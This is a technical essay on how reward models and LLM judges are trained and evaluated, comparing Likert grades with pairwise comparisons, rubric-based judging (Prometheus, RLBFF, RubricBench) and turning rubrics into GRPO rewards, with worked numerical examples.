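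When people judged by comparing, unselected Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time. Selecting answers with the reward model trained on grades raised this by 5.3 points, and using the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people judged by grading, the gains were 5.0 points with the grade-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one. The researchers concluded that each evaluation format favours the models trained with it. The human data support this only for comparisons, because the grade-trained model's 0.7-point advantage under grading amounts to about four instructions out of 553.

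The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge and the reward models were of another type, RoBERTa-Large. When the judge graded the answers, those selected with grades won 47.7% of the time and those selected with comparisons won 42.0%. When it compared them, the win rates were 43.9% and 47.3%. To rule out an effect of the loss function, the researchers converted the grades into comparisons and trained a third reward model on them with the same loss as for real comparisons. Its selections won 46% of the time when judged by grades and 45% when judged by comparisons, so much of the difference seems to lie in the judgments themselves. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied all the training data, and each reward model did best when GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same kind of verdict as it had for that model's training data.

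A claim that one format trains better models therefore needs to say how someone tested them. RewardBench tests reward models on comparisons, which could put regression reward models at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found little difference when they trained both kinds on the same prompts and answers, starting each time from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B:

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
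|---|---|
| Regression, all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The scaled loss was the researchers' own addition. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats every comparison alike, but these annotators had also said how strongly they preferred the winner. With m as the strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", the scaled loss is

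−m · log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The scaled loss has the same effect as including a strong comparison three times in the data. The older margin loss, −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) − m), pushes the model toward a larger lead when the preference is stronger. Suppose people thought one answer was much better than the other. If the reward model correctly puts that answer ahead by 1 point, the margin loss is still 2.13, while the scaled loss is only 0.94. If the model puts it 3 points behind, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss thus concentrates the penalty on serious mistakes.

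The best regression model's 0.3-point lead over the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch is too small to mean much. It corresponds to about 9 of the 2,985 tasks, if each counts equally. The researchers also chose between saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, and again tuned the attribute weights on the benchmark. When they removed 42 training prompts that shared some wording with the benchmark, less than half a percent of the total, and retrained the 93.7 model, it scored 93.3. That drop is larger than the gap between the two formats.

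There is better evidence that grades and comparisons complement each other. A second round of training on real comparisons raised the regression model from 93.0 to 93.7. When the researchers replaced those comparisons with ones derived from the helpfulness grades, the score was 92.9. (The final step to 94.1 came from pushing the model's weights further in the direction in which the second round had moved them.)

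Real comparisons also did better when Wang and colleagues trained a policy on them without a reward model. The policy scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.8 on Arena Hard, against 32.6 and 47.7 for one trained on comparisons derived from grades. On MT-Bench the two were almost level, at 8.66 and 8.61. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard use a GPT-4 judge that compares answers, while on MT-Bench the judge grades them, so these results fit the pattern Bansal and colleagues described. The near tie could also mean that MT-Bench is just worse at telling good models apart.

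A larger comparison strongly favoured grades. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 language models of up to about 10 billion parameters on the same two sets of judgments. Regression scored higher than Bradley-Terry training on RewardBench for 37 of the models, by an average of about 13 points across all 40. For Llama 3.1 8B, regression scored 83.2 and Bradley-Terry 68.7. The researchers found that Bradley-Terry training overfitted more and was less stable, and suggested that the gap shrinks with stronger models. Their figures don't show this clearly. The gap was 15.8 points for Gemma 2 9B, the best regression model, and the models for which it nearly vanished mostly had fewer than 3 billion parameters.

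This gap is not a reliable measure of how much less information comparisons contain. Ahrabian and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the strength of preferences. They also used real comparisons to choose the weights for combining the five predicted grades, so their regression models benefited from both formats. Many of the Bradley-Terry models scored below 60, not far above the 50 expected from guessing, which suggests that training had failed. The comparison-trained model underlying ArmoRM, similar in size to the larger models here, scored 83.6. Grades seem easier to learn from when the dataset and the model are both small.

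### How much better one answer is

The gain from the scaled loss fits a more general argument in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). Suppose one model corrects a dangerous error on a medical question, and another writes slightly nicer answers to two harmless questions. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although most people would rather have the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the model a developer would most prefer if it has only the winners of comparisons between answers to the same prompt, because such data do not record how much each improvement matters.

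The Bradley-Terry formula estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose it. But people would almost always choose an answer with one fewer spelling mistake, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat these improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so these frequencies are usually unavailable.

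Grades on a Likert scale do not fully solve this problem. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer graded 5 is not five times as good as one graded 1, and that the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. They instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The labellers reported that naming a price made each judgment take only about 6% to 10% longer. A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. Part of that advantage is expected, because the researchers tested on the same kind of judgment they had trained on. But the method also improved results on Arena Hard, which uses ordinary comparisons.

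Putting a price on switching from one answer to another is still a way of comparing them, so developers can record how strong a preference is without grading each answer on its own. Wang and colleagues did this with three levels of preference. Unlike a grade, though, even a price doesn't show whether both answers are bad.

### LLM judges and irrelevant features

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats using the same four open language models as judges and the same answers. The researchers took pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions and rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more complex or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The rewritten answer became the winner about 35% of the time in direct comparisons and about 9% of the time when the judges graded each answer from 1 to 7.

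Tripathi and colleagues created answers that followed every formatting instruction equally well. Judges gave these answers identical grades in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Identical grades could also mean that the scale was too coarse or that the judges missed real differences, so the researchers made other answers that broke one, two or three instructions and rewrote them in a confident tone. The grades still reliably put the correct answer first, while the comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the confident answer had broken only one or two instructions. On this task, the judges gave more weight to tone when comparing than when grading, even though the prompt told them to assess only the formatting instructions.

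A judge forced to pick a winner can also pick one when its grades for the answers barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes two small OpenAI models whose average grades for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, neither a statistically significant difference. The models still picked winners in direct comparisons, and on many questions with nearly equal grades the winner changed when the researchers asked again. Comparisons can also be inconsistent with each other. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, two Llama 3 models preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 7.6% and 10.8% of cases. Grades can't be inconsistent in this way, because they place all the answers on a single scale.

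Ties can also make grading look worse than it is. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), LLM judges sometimes did worse than chance at predicting which of two research hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. They improved when asked directly which hypothesis was better, and the researchers attributed this to the lack of a tie option. But the verdicts also shifted considerably when the question asked whether one hypothesis was "worse" or "better" than the other.

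*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that most inconsistency in verdicts comes from close pairs, which matter least for ranking. Close pairs can still matter in training, because a reward model that learns from them can pick up whatever feature decided them. If that feature was a confident tone, the policy will learn to sound confident.

### One judgment or two

When people have detailed guidelines, grades and comparisons mostly seem to measure the same thing with different precision. In HelpSteer2-Preference, large gaps in grades went with strong preferences, and most of the mismatches were ties or slight preferences. Even among the crowd workers, the two answers' grades were closer when the formats produced opposite winners (1.28 points apart on average) than when they agreed (1.58). The finer precision of comparisons could also explain why real comparisons improved a reward model and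 ones derived from grades did not, since a derived comparison adds no information to the grades it came from.

Precision is unlikely to explain everything when the guidelines are loose. One task in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred a rambling story about sharing an orange, and one said it managed "to make a riddle out of it" while the other answer was boring. The people who graded the story on its own checked it against the rules, found that it broke nearly all of them, and gave it 2, 1 and 2 out of 7. The other answer got 4, 4 and 5. The example can't prove that the format changed anyone's mind, because the graders and the people who compared were different people. It also doesn't show a general tendency,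 because the paper's abstract describes the reverse, that graders reward dense answers and people who compare care more about accuracy.

According to Wang and colleagues, the survey researchers Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick found in 1985 that rating and ranking give similar pictures of people's overall preferences but capture different aspects of them. Evidence from language models suggests the same about human graders, whose grades and comparisons disagree mainly on close pairs and probably disagree more where the guidelines leave more to taste. The evidence that the format changes the judgment itself is stronger for LLM judges, because the same model, given the same answers and told to apply the same criterion, was swayed by tone far more often when it compared answers than when it graded them.

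## How does a model learn to grade by a written rubric?

A reward model that predicts fixed attributes, such as the five in HelpSteer, can't grade anything else without new data and more training. Someone who wants to know whether an email is formal enough to send to their boss needs a grader that can read a new criterion and apply it. In 2023 GPT-4 could do this, but it was expensive to use at scale, and OpenAI could change it at any time. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) trained a small open model to do it instead.

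### Prometheus

For the question about the Berlin Wall, the input to Prometheus might look like this:

| Part of the input | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "In two sentences, tell me when and why the Berlin Wall fell." |
| Answer to grade | Answer B, which is accurate but runs to five paragraphs |
| Reference answer, worth a 5 | Two accurate sentences |
| Criterion | Does the answer keep to the length the user asked for? |
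| Description of each score | 1: ignores the limit; 2: far over it; 3: clearly over it; 4: slightly over it; 5: keeps to it |

Prometheus first writes feedback on the answer and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. In this example, it might write that the answer has five paragraphs instead of two sentences, and it would give a score of 1. Its prompt includes an instruction to grade "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". The prompt also includes a reference answer, so the model doesn't have to work out a good answer itself.

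GPT-4 wrote nearly all of Prometheus's training data. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, showed GPT-4 four of them at a time and asked for a new one. After ten rounds of inventing and paraphrasing, they had 1,000 rubrics. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, each with a reference answer. It then wrote five more answers to each instruction, one for each score, and feedback justifying each answer's score. This produced 100,000 answers, 20,000 at each score. The researchers asked for answers about as long as the reference answer so that Prometheus wouldn't learn to reward length.

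GPT-4 received each score before it wrote the answer, so a 2 in this dataset means that GPT-4 was instructed to write an answer worth a 2. Nobody checked each answer against its score.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 Chat on this data and compared the 13-billion-parameter version with crowd workers on 45 answers, each with its own rubric. Its grades correlated with theirs at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With only 45 answers, the small lead over GPT-4 means little. The test also left out maths and coding, and some of its items came from a dataset that GPT-4 had written in the same way as the training data. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same model's correlation with human grades was only 0.449 on FLASK, a benchmark with 2,000 answers and 12 broader rubrics, compared with 0.679 for a later version of GPT-4.

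The crowd workers preferred Prometheus's written feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of cases, often because GPT-4's was too general. This is weak evidence that Prometheus's feedback was more accurate. In one example, a user asked which way a man is facing if, just after sunrise, a pole's shadow falls to his right. The answer being graded was east. GPT-4 gave it a 3 and correctly explained that the man is facing south. Prometheus gave it a 1, but its feedback wrongly gave the direction as west. The crowd workers still rejected GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

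Prometheus 2 can also compare two answers under a named criterion. To train it, Kim, Suk and colleagues paired up the five answers to each instruction, took the one with the higher intended score as the winner, and had GPT-4 write feedback on the differences. They trained one copy of a model on grades and another on comparisons, then merged the two. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of the two models' parameters:

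θ = α · θ_grades + (1 − α) · θ_comparisons

Merging worked better than training one model on both kinds of data. On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with people's scores. Some of this improvement probably came from a better starting model, since Mixtral scored 0.420 before this training and Llama 2 only 0.263.

### Does the grader follow the rubric?

A model can agree closely with other graders without using the rubric. Kim, Shin and colleagues retrained the smaller version of Prometheus without showing it any rubrics. On new instructions written for the original 1,000 rubrics, its correlation with GPT-4's intended scores fell only from 0.860 to 0.837. An answer that GPT-4 wrote to deserve a 1 is usually poor by most standards, and the reference answer shows what a 5 looks like, so the model could often guess the grade without knowing the criterion. The rubric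 mattered more when the criteria were new, where removing it lowered the correlation from 0.847 to 0.745. Removing the reference answer instead lowered it further, to 0.626.

A model that follows its rubric changes a grade when the requirements change, and keeps it when only the presentation of the rubric changes. One test is to keep the answer the same and rewrite the criterion. If the criterion for the Berlin Wall answer changes from "keeps to two sentences" to "explains the causes at length", Answer B's grade should rise from low to high. A model that grades only on accuracy would give it a high grade both times.

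In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse the meaning of each criterion for 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. Qwen2.5-7B then judged the same answer under the original and reversed criteria. Its verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

The judge may have been right not to flip some of those verdicts. An answer that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor". But the judge also did badly when the researchers kept the criterion and changed the answer. They used a model to write one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it, and the verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Qwen2.5-7B is a small judge, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest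 current models. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that read both images and text, avoids model-written reversals by collecting human preferences on each criterion separately. In some pairs, people prefer one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion, so a judge has to change its choice with the criterion to agree with them.

Stronger models also react to changes that shouldn't matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the descriptions in each rubric but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade. They converted the new grades back to the usual scale and checked how often they matched the old ones. Judges don't always repeat their own grades, so the researchers also ran the original rubric twice and measured the bias as

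Δ = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On a set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 repeated its own grade 86.2% of the time and gave the equivalent grade 81.9% of the time when the scale was reversed, a drop of about 4 points. Gemma 4 31B ended at a similar rate, 80.8%, but it started at 97.7%, so the reversal affected it more, with a drop of 17 points. The drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and GPT-5.4 lost 15.5 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. These results show that judges respond partly to the number itself, though ordinary use should cause less trouble than this test because few people would write a rubric in which 1 is the best grade.

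Rubrics with several criteria leave more room for a judge's own preferences. If one answer is more complete and the other is more concise, a rubric without weights doesn't determine which is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, told six open models which answer was better on each of five criteria. The models were told to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria conflicted, they were to call the result undetermined and not decide by majority vote. The models got every clear case right but still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, and it was always the answer that was better on more criteria.

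Models that reason before they answer made this mistake in only 2 of 9,720 judgments, but this test gave them the result on each criterion and an explicit rule. When GPT-6.1-sol had to read the answers itself, under a rubric that didn't explain how to settle conflicts, it named a winner in 29.8% of 400 conflicts without stating the trade-off it had used. Better reasoning helps a judge apply a rule, but the judge can't work out from reasoning alone how much completeness the rubric's author would give up for brevity.

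Judging several criteria in one prompt can also distort the verdict on each. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the answer being graded stays the same. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time, although that takes a separate call to the judge for each criterion.

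### Training on yes-or-no principles

Prometheus learned from criteria mostly generated by GPT-4, whereas *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its criteria from people. RLBFF stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. Researchers at NVIDIA built it on HelpSteer3's written comments about 40,821 pairs of answers. Up to three annotators had written a paragraph about each answer.

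DeepSeek V3 turned each paragraph into a list of principles and marked whether the answer satisfied each one. If an annotator had written that some code followed the request but needed comments, the list might include "follows the user's requirements: yes" and "includes inline comments: no". In early trials without supporting quotations, the model often invented principles, so the researchers required it to quote the passage behind each one. A program then compared the quotations with the original text and rejected the 2.2% that didn't match closely enough. Three volunteers later checked 126 of the principles and accepted 88.9% by majority vote.

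The researchers chose yes or no over a Likert scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. They argue that this gets worse with narrow principles, since people may agree that an answer is concise but not on whether it is "very concise". A yes-or-no question has only one boundary to agree on, instead of the four in a five-step scale. People can still put that boundary in different places, and answers close to it have no good label. DeepSeek V3 marked 13.8% of the principles as "partially" satisfied, and the researchers discarded these because nobody could say whether "partially" meant 10% or 90%. A grader trained this way is therefore trained on few of the borderline cases in which a scale would be most useful.

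The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". Its reward is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90%, the reward is about 2.2, and at 99% it is about 4.6. The labels are yes or no, but the reward is a continuous number that can rank answers. A higher reward for "conciseness" means the model is more confident that the answer is concise, which is not quite the same as the answer being more concise.

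Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested a version that answers immediately, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and a slower one that reasons first, built on Qwen3-32B. They used three benchmarks. RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety, and JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers, only one of which is objectively correct. They built the third, PrincipleBench, to test whether a reward model can apply a named principle such as clarity or avoiding repetition.

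| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on the same prompts and answers | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes-or-no principles, immediate | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes-or-no principles, with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything | 83.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 |

*RewardAnything* (2025) describes a model that also takes a written principle but ranks a list of answers at once. On JudgeBench, it chose the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It chose correctly in both orders 62.6% of the time. NVIDIA's models grade each answer separately, so the order can't affect their grades.

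The gains on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are large, but the evidence that the model follows its principles is weaker. PrincipleBench contains 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied the principle and the other didn't. The Bradley-Terry model isn't given the principle, but it scored only 2.1 points lower than the best model, a difference of about ten pairs. In most of these pairs, the answer that satisfies the principle is probably also better overall, so a model can score well without using the principle. A stricter benchmark would include many pairs in which the answer that is worse overall satisfies the principle.

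RM-Bench and JudgeBench don't come with principles, so the researchers chose one for each category. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems, they used "ethical compliance", without explaining why. With that principle, the immediate model chose the correct solution 74.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% when they used "accuracy of information" for every category. It seems unlikely that the model judged these solutions by their ethics, so although the wording of the principle affected the rewards, the effect may not have come from its meaning.

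The researchers also used the reasoning version to train a policy, Qwen3-32B, without showing it the principles. Its score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. Some of this advantage may come from the reward model's reasoning, which the Bradley-Terry model lacked.

### What the consensus filter removes

DeepSeek V3 extracted 1.2 million principles. The researchers thought a point raised by only one annotator might be subjective, so they kept a principle only if all of an answer's annotators had raised a similar one. Annotators use different words for the same idea, so another model turned each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers counted two principles as similar if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8. About 100,000 principles remained, and merging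 those with the same meaning left roughly 33,000.

This test is demanding for points that only some people would mention. Suppose each of three annotators independently has the same chance p of raising a point. If one of them raises it, the chance that the other two also do is p². A point that nine in ten people would mention therefore passes 81% of the time, compared with 25% for one that half would mention and 1% for one that a tenth would mention.

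The filter therefore removes idiosyncratic complaints, but it also removes a comment about a subtle factual error that only one annotator was expert enough to spot. It would remove a minority's objection to a joke or a form of address, even if everyone in that minority felt strongly about it. It also tends to remove specific comments, because three people are more likely to mention "clarity" than to make the same remark about the third paragraph. More than half of the surviving principles are a single word, and the most common words are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". Wang, Zeng and colleagues accepted losing some correct principles to have fewer bad ones.

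As the paper describes it, the filter compares which principles annotators raised, not their verdicts on them, so some disagreements remain. If two annotators found an answer clear and a third found it confusing, all three would have raised clarity, and the filter would not remove their disagreement.

The researchers also tried looser and stricter filters than the default similarity threshold of 0.8, which gave a JudgeBench score of 76.3. A threshold of 0.7 left 95,000 examples and gave a score of 72.3, while 0.9 left only 11,000 and gave 73.7. But JudgeBench tests correctness, and a point about correctness that three people raise independently is likely to be sound. We can't tell from these scores whether the filter improves a model's judgment of humour or tone, where a minority may have a different preference without being wrong.

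### Can models write the rubric too?

NVIDIA's principles came from the written comments of more than 7,000 people. A model that could write good rubrics by itself would save most of that work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 hard pairs of answers they chose from existing datasets. In many pairs, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident.

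Two people independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, so that they couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite. Each rubric had 2 to 10 yes-or-no items. Some items covered explicit requests, and others covered things the prompt only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer then merged the two rubrics, keeping only criteria both writers agreed on and removing any that seemed subjective or unnecessary.

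The researchers asked several models to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with the human one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of them:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

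Without a rubric, some judges did worse than chance because the researchers had selected misleading pairs of answers. Writing their own rubrics helped every judge, but human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Extra computing didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it wrote for each prompt, but just two human criteria brought it to 75.4%. Human rubrics would probably help less on ordinary pairs, where the better answer is easier to recognise.

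The model-written rubrics included only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on which of five methods generated them. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched none of the human ones. An unmatched criterion, which Zhang and colleagues call a "hallucination", can still be reasonable even though two annotators and a reviewer left it out.

In one example, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the answer to note the missing interest rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, which favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. The human rubric is defensible, but someone who wanted a rough idea might prefer an estimate with a stated assumption. Human rubrics may therefore help partly because they give the judge information about what these annotators wanted, which it couldn't have worked out from the prompt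 alone.

Even with human-written rubrics, the judge didn't always apply the criteria correctly. One rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste into a program. The judge marked one answer as failing this requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a health consideration that wasn't in the rubric.

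More recent work suggests that models can come up with most of the right criteria but struggle to choose among them. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) used GPT-5.6-sol to write rubrics for reviewing documents in company takeovers. The model searched the documents in five ways, for example by contract clause or by stated fact, and produced a large pool of candidate criteria. On four new tasks, the pool covered 87.6% of the criteria in rubrics by senior professionals. When the researchers automatically selected 60 candidates for each task, coverage fell to 34.9%, although a different 60 could have matched the whole pool's coverage. Their selection method favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so it probably chose many near-duplicates. A better method might recover much of the lost coverage. The same model decided which criteria matched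 the professionals' criteria, and no person checked its decisions.

People can also have trouble setting priorities. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks. In 10 of them, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight, so an answer could fail an important requirement and still score well. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing a panel of five experts, and in some of the 10 cases the experts who wrote the rubric may have understood the task better than the panel did.

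## How does a rubric become a reward?

A judge that checks an answer against a rubric produces several verdicts, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final result or run the code and give a reward of 1 or 0. Few medical questions have answers that a program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the program with a judge and a rubric. They point out that the 1-or-0 reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

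### Rubrics as Rewards

The Scale AI researchers began with about 20,000 questions in medicine and 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o used these answers to write a rubric for each medical question, and o3-mini did the same for the science questions. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question, each clear enough for a non-specialist to check, and the models wrote 7.5 on average. Each criterion had one of four labels: Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

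One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric's two Essential criteria are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150. The Important criteria include explaining why the first dose should only partly correct the acidity.

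During training, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric.

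This formula works only if each pitfall is worded so that an answer meets the criterion, and earns the 0.9, by avoiding the mistake. The instructions for writing rubrics used the opposite convention, in which a pitfall such as "Does not mention…" describes the mistake itself and has a negative weight. Someone has to reword such a criterion before giving it a positive weight, or the formula will reward answers that make the mistake.

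In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer with the whole rubric in view and gives one grade from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. This method doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights, but it also doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria. It needs only 16 grades for an average medical question, compared with about 120 separate verdicts under explicit aggregation.

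### Comparing each answer with its group

The policy learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward the policy will earn, so that it can tell whether an answer did better than expected. GRPO does without this network and uses the average reward of the group of answers instead. Each answer's advantage is

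Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

GRPO therefore discards much of the information that a grade adds to a comparison. If all 16 answers are dangerous, the least dangerous one still becomes more likely. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whether the answers were excellent or useless. Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide how much better the good answers are. If eight answers score 0.70 and eight score 0.75, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1.

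Only the order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores remain. Both depend on how the rubric combines its criterion scores into a total.

### How minor merits can buy off a major fault

Suppose a shortened rubric for the bicarbonate question has one criterion of each kind, and the policy writes these two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
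| Essential: recommends about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Important: explains why the first dose should be a partial correction | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Optional: explains what the patient's base deficit indicates | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Pitfall: avoids recommending all 780 at once | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

The user asked for a dose. Answer P gives the right one and little else, while Answer Q discusses the case well but never gives a dose. Both get the same weighted sum. If the other 14 answers in the group only avoided the pitfall, they would score 0.31, and GRPO would give P and Q the same advantage of about 2.6. Training would then encourage the answer without a dose as strongly as the one with the correct dose.

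This conflicts with GPT-4o's instructions for writing the rubrics, under which an answer that misses an Essential criterion is "invalid". Longer rubrics make the conflict worse. With the average mix of criteria in the medical dataset, an answer that missed one Essential criterion but met every other criterion would score about 0.82. An answer that met every Essential criterion and avoided every pitfall, but did nothing else, would score about 0.58.

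A developer could raise the Essential weight, but the weight needed depends on the rubric. Any weight above 1.0 puts P ahead of Q here, while a rubric with five Important criteria would need more than 3.5 to outweigh them all. A developer could also give no reward unless the answer meets every Essential criterion. That rule works well once the policy sometimes succeeds. Before then, every answer in a group may score 0, so GRPO can't favor the ones that came closest.

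With implicit aggregation, the judge can treat a missing dose as disqualifying, but its prompt doesn't include that rule. Under the prompt, an answer that violates multiple criteria should get a lower score. P violates two criteria and Q only one, so a judge that applied the prompt literally might prefer Q.

### How much the rubric helps

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. They trained policies on 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All three rubric methods in the comparison used implicit aggregation.

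| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct Likert: the judge grades the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Reference Likert: the judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer improved on the direct Likert grade by 8.1 points. Giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric improved on it by 7.8 points, and using the reference answer to write the rubric helped most, by 12.0 points. The researchers say that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than grading with a reference answer and no rubric, but the gap was only 0.3 points. The model's rubrics beat the doctors' by 1.1 points, which is also too small a lead to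 show that models write better rubrics.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the main tests, so a policy that had merely learned this judge's tastes would also have scored well. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, partly answer this worry, because each question has a known correct option. In the main experiments, the policy trained with implicit rubric rewards did up to 7% better there than the one trained on direct Likert grades, and up to 31% better on HealthBench. (Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points.)

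A single generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each question. Its four equally weighted criteria covered correctness, completeness, concision and practical help. Gunjal and colleagues explain that such criteria miss what a particular question requires and how answers to it tend to fail. The generic rubric used explicit aggregation while the best method used implicit aggregation, so this difference may account for part of the gap between them.

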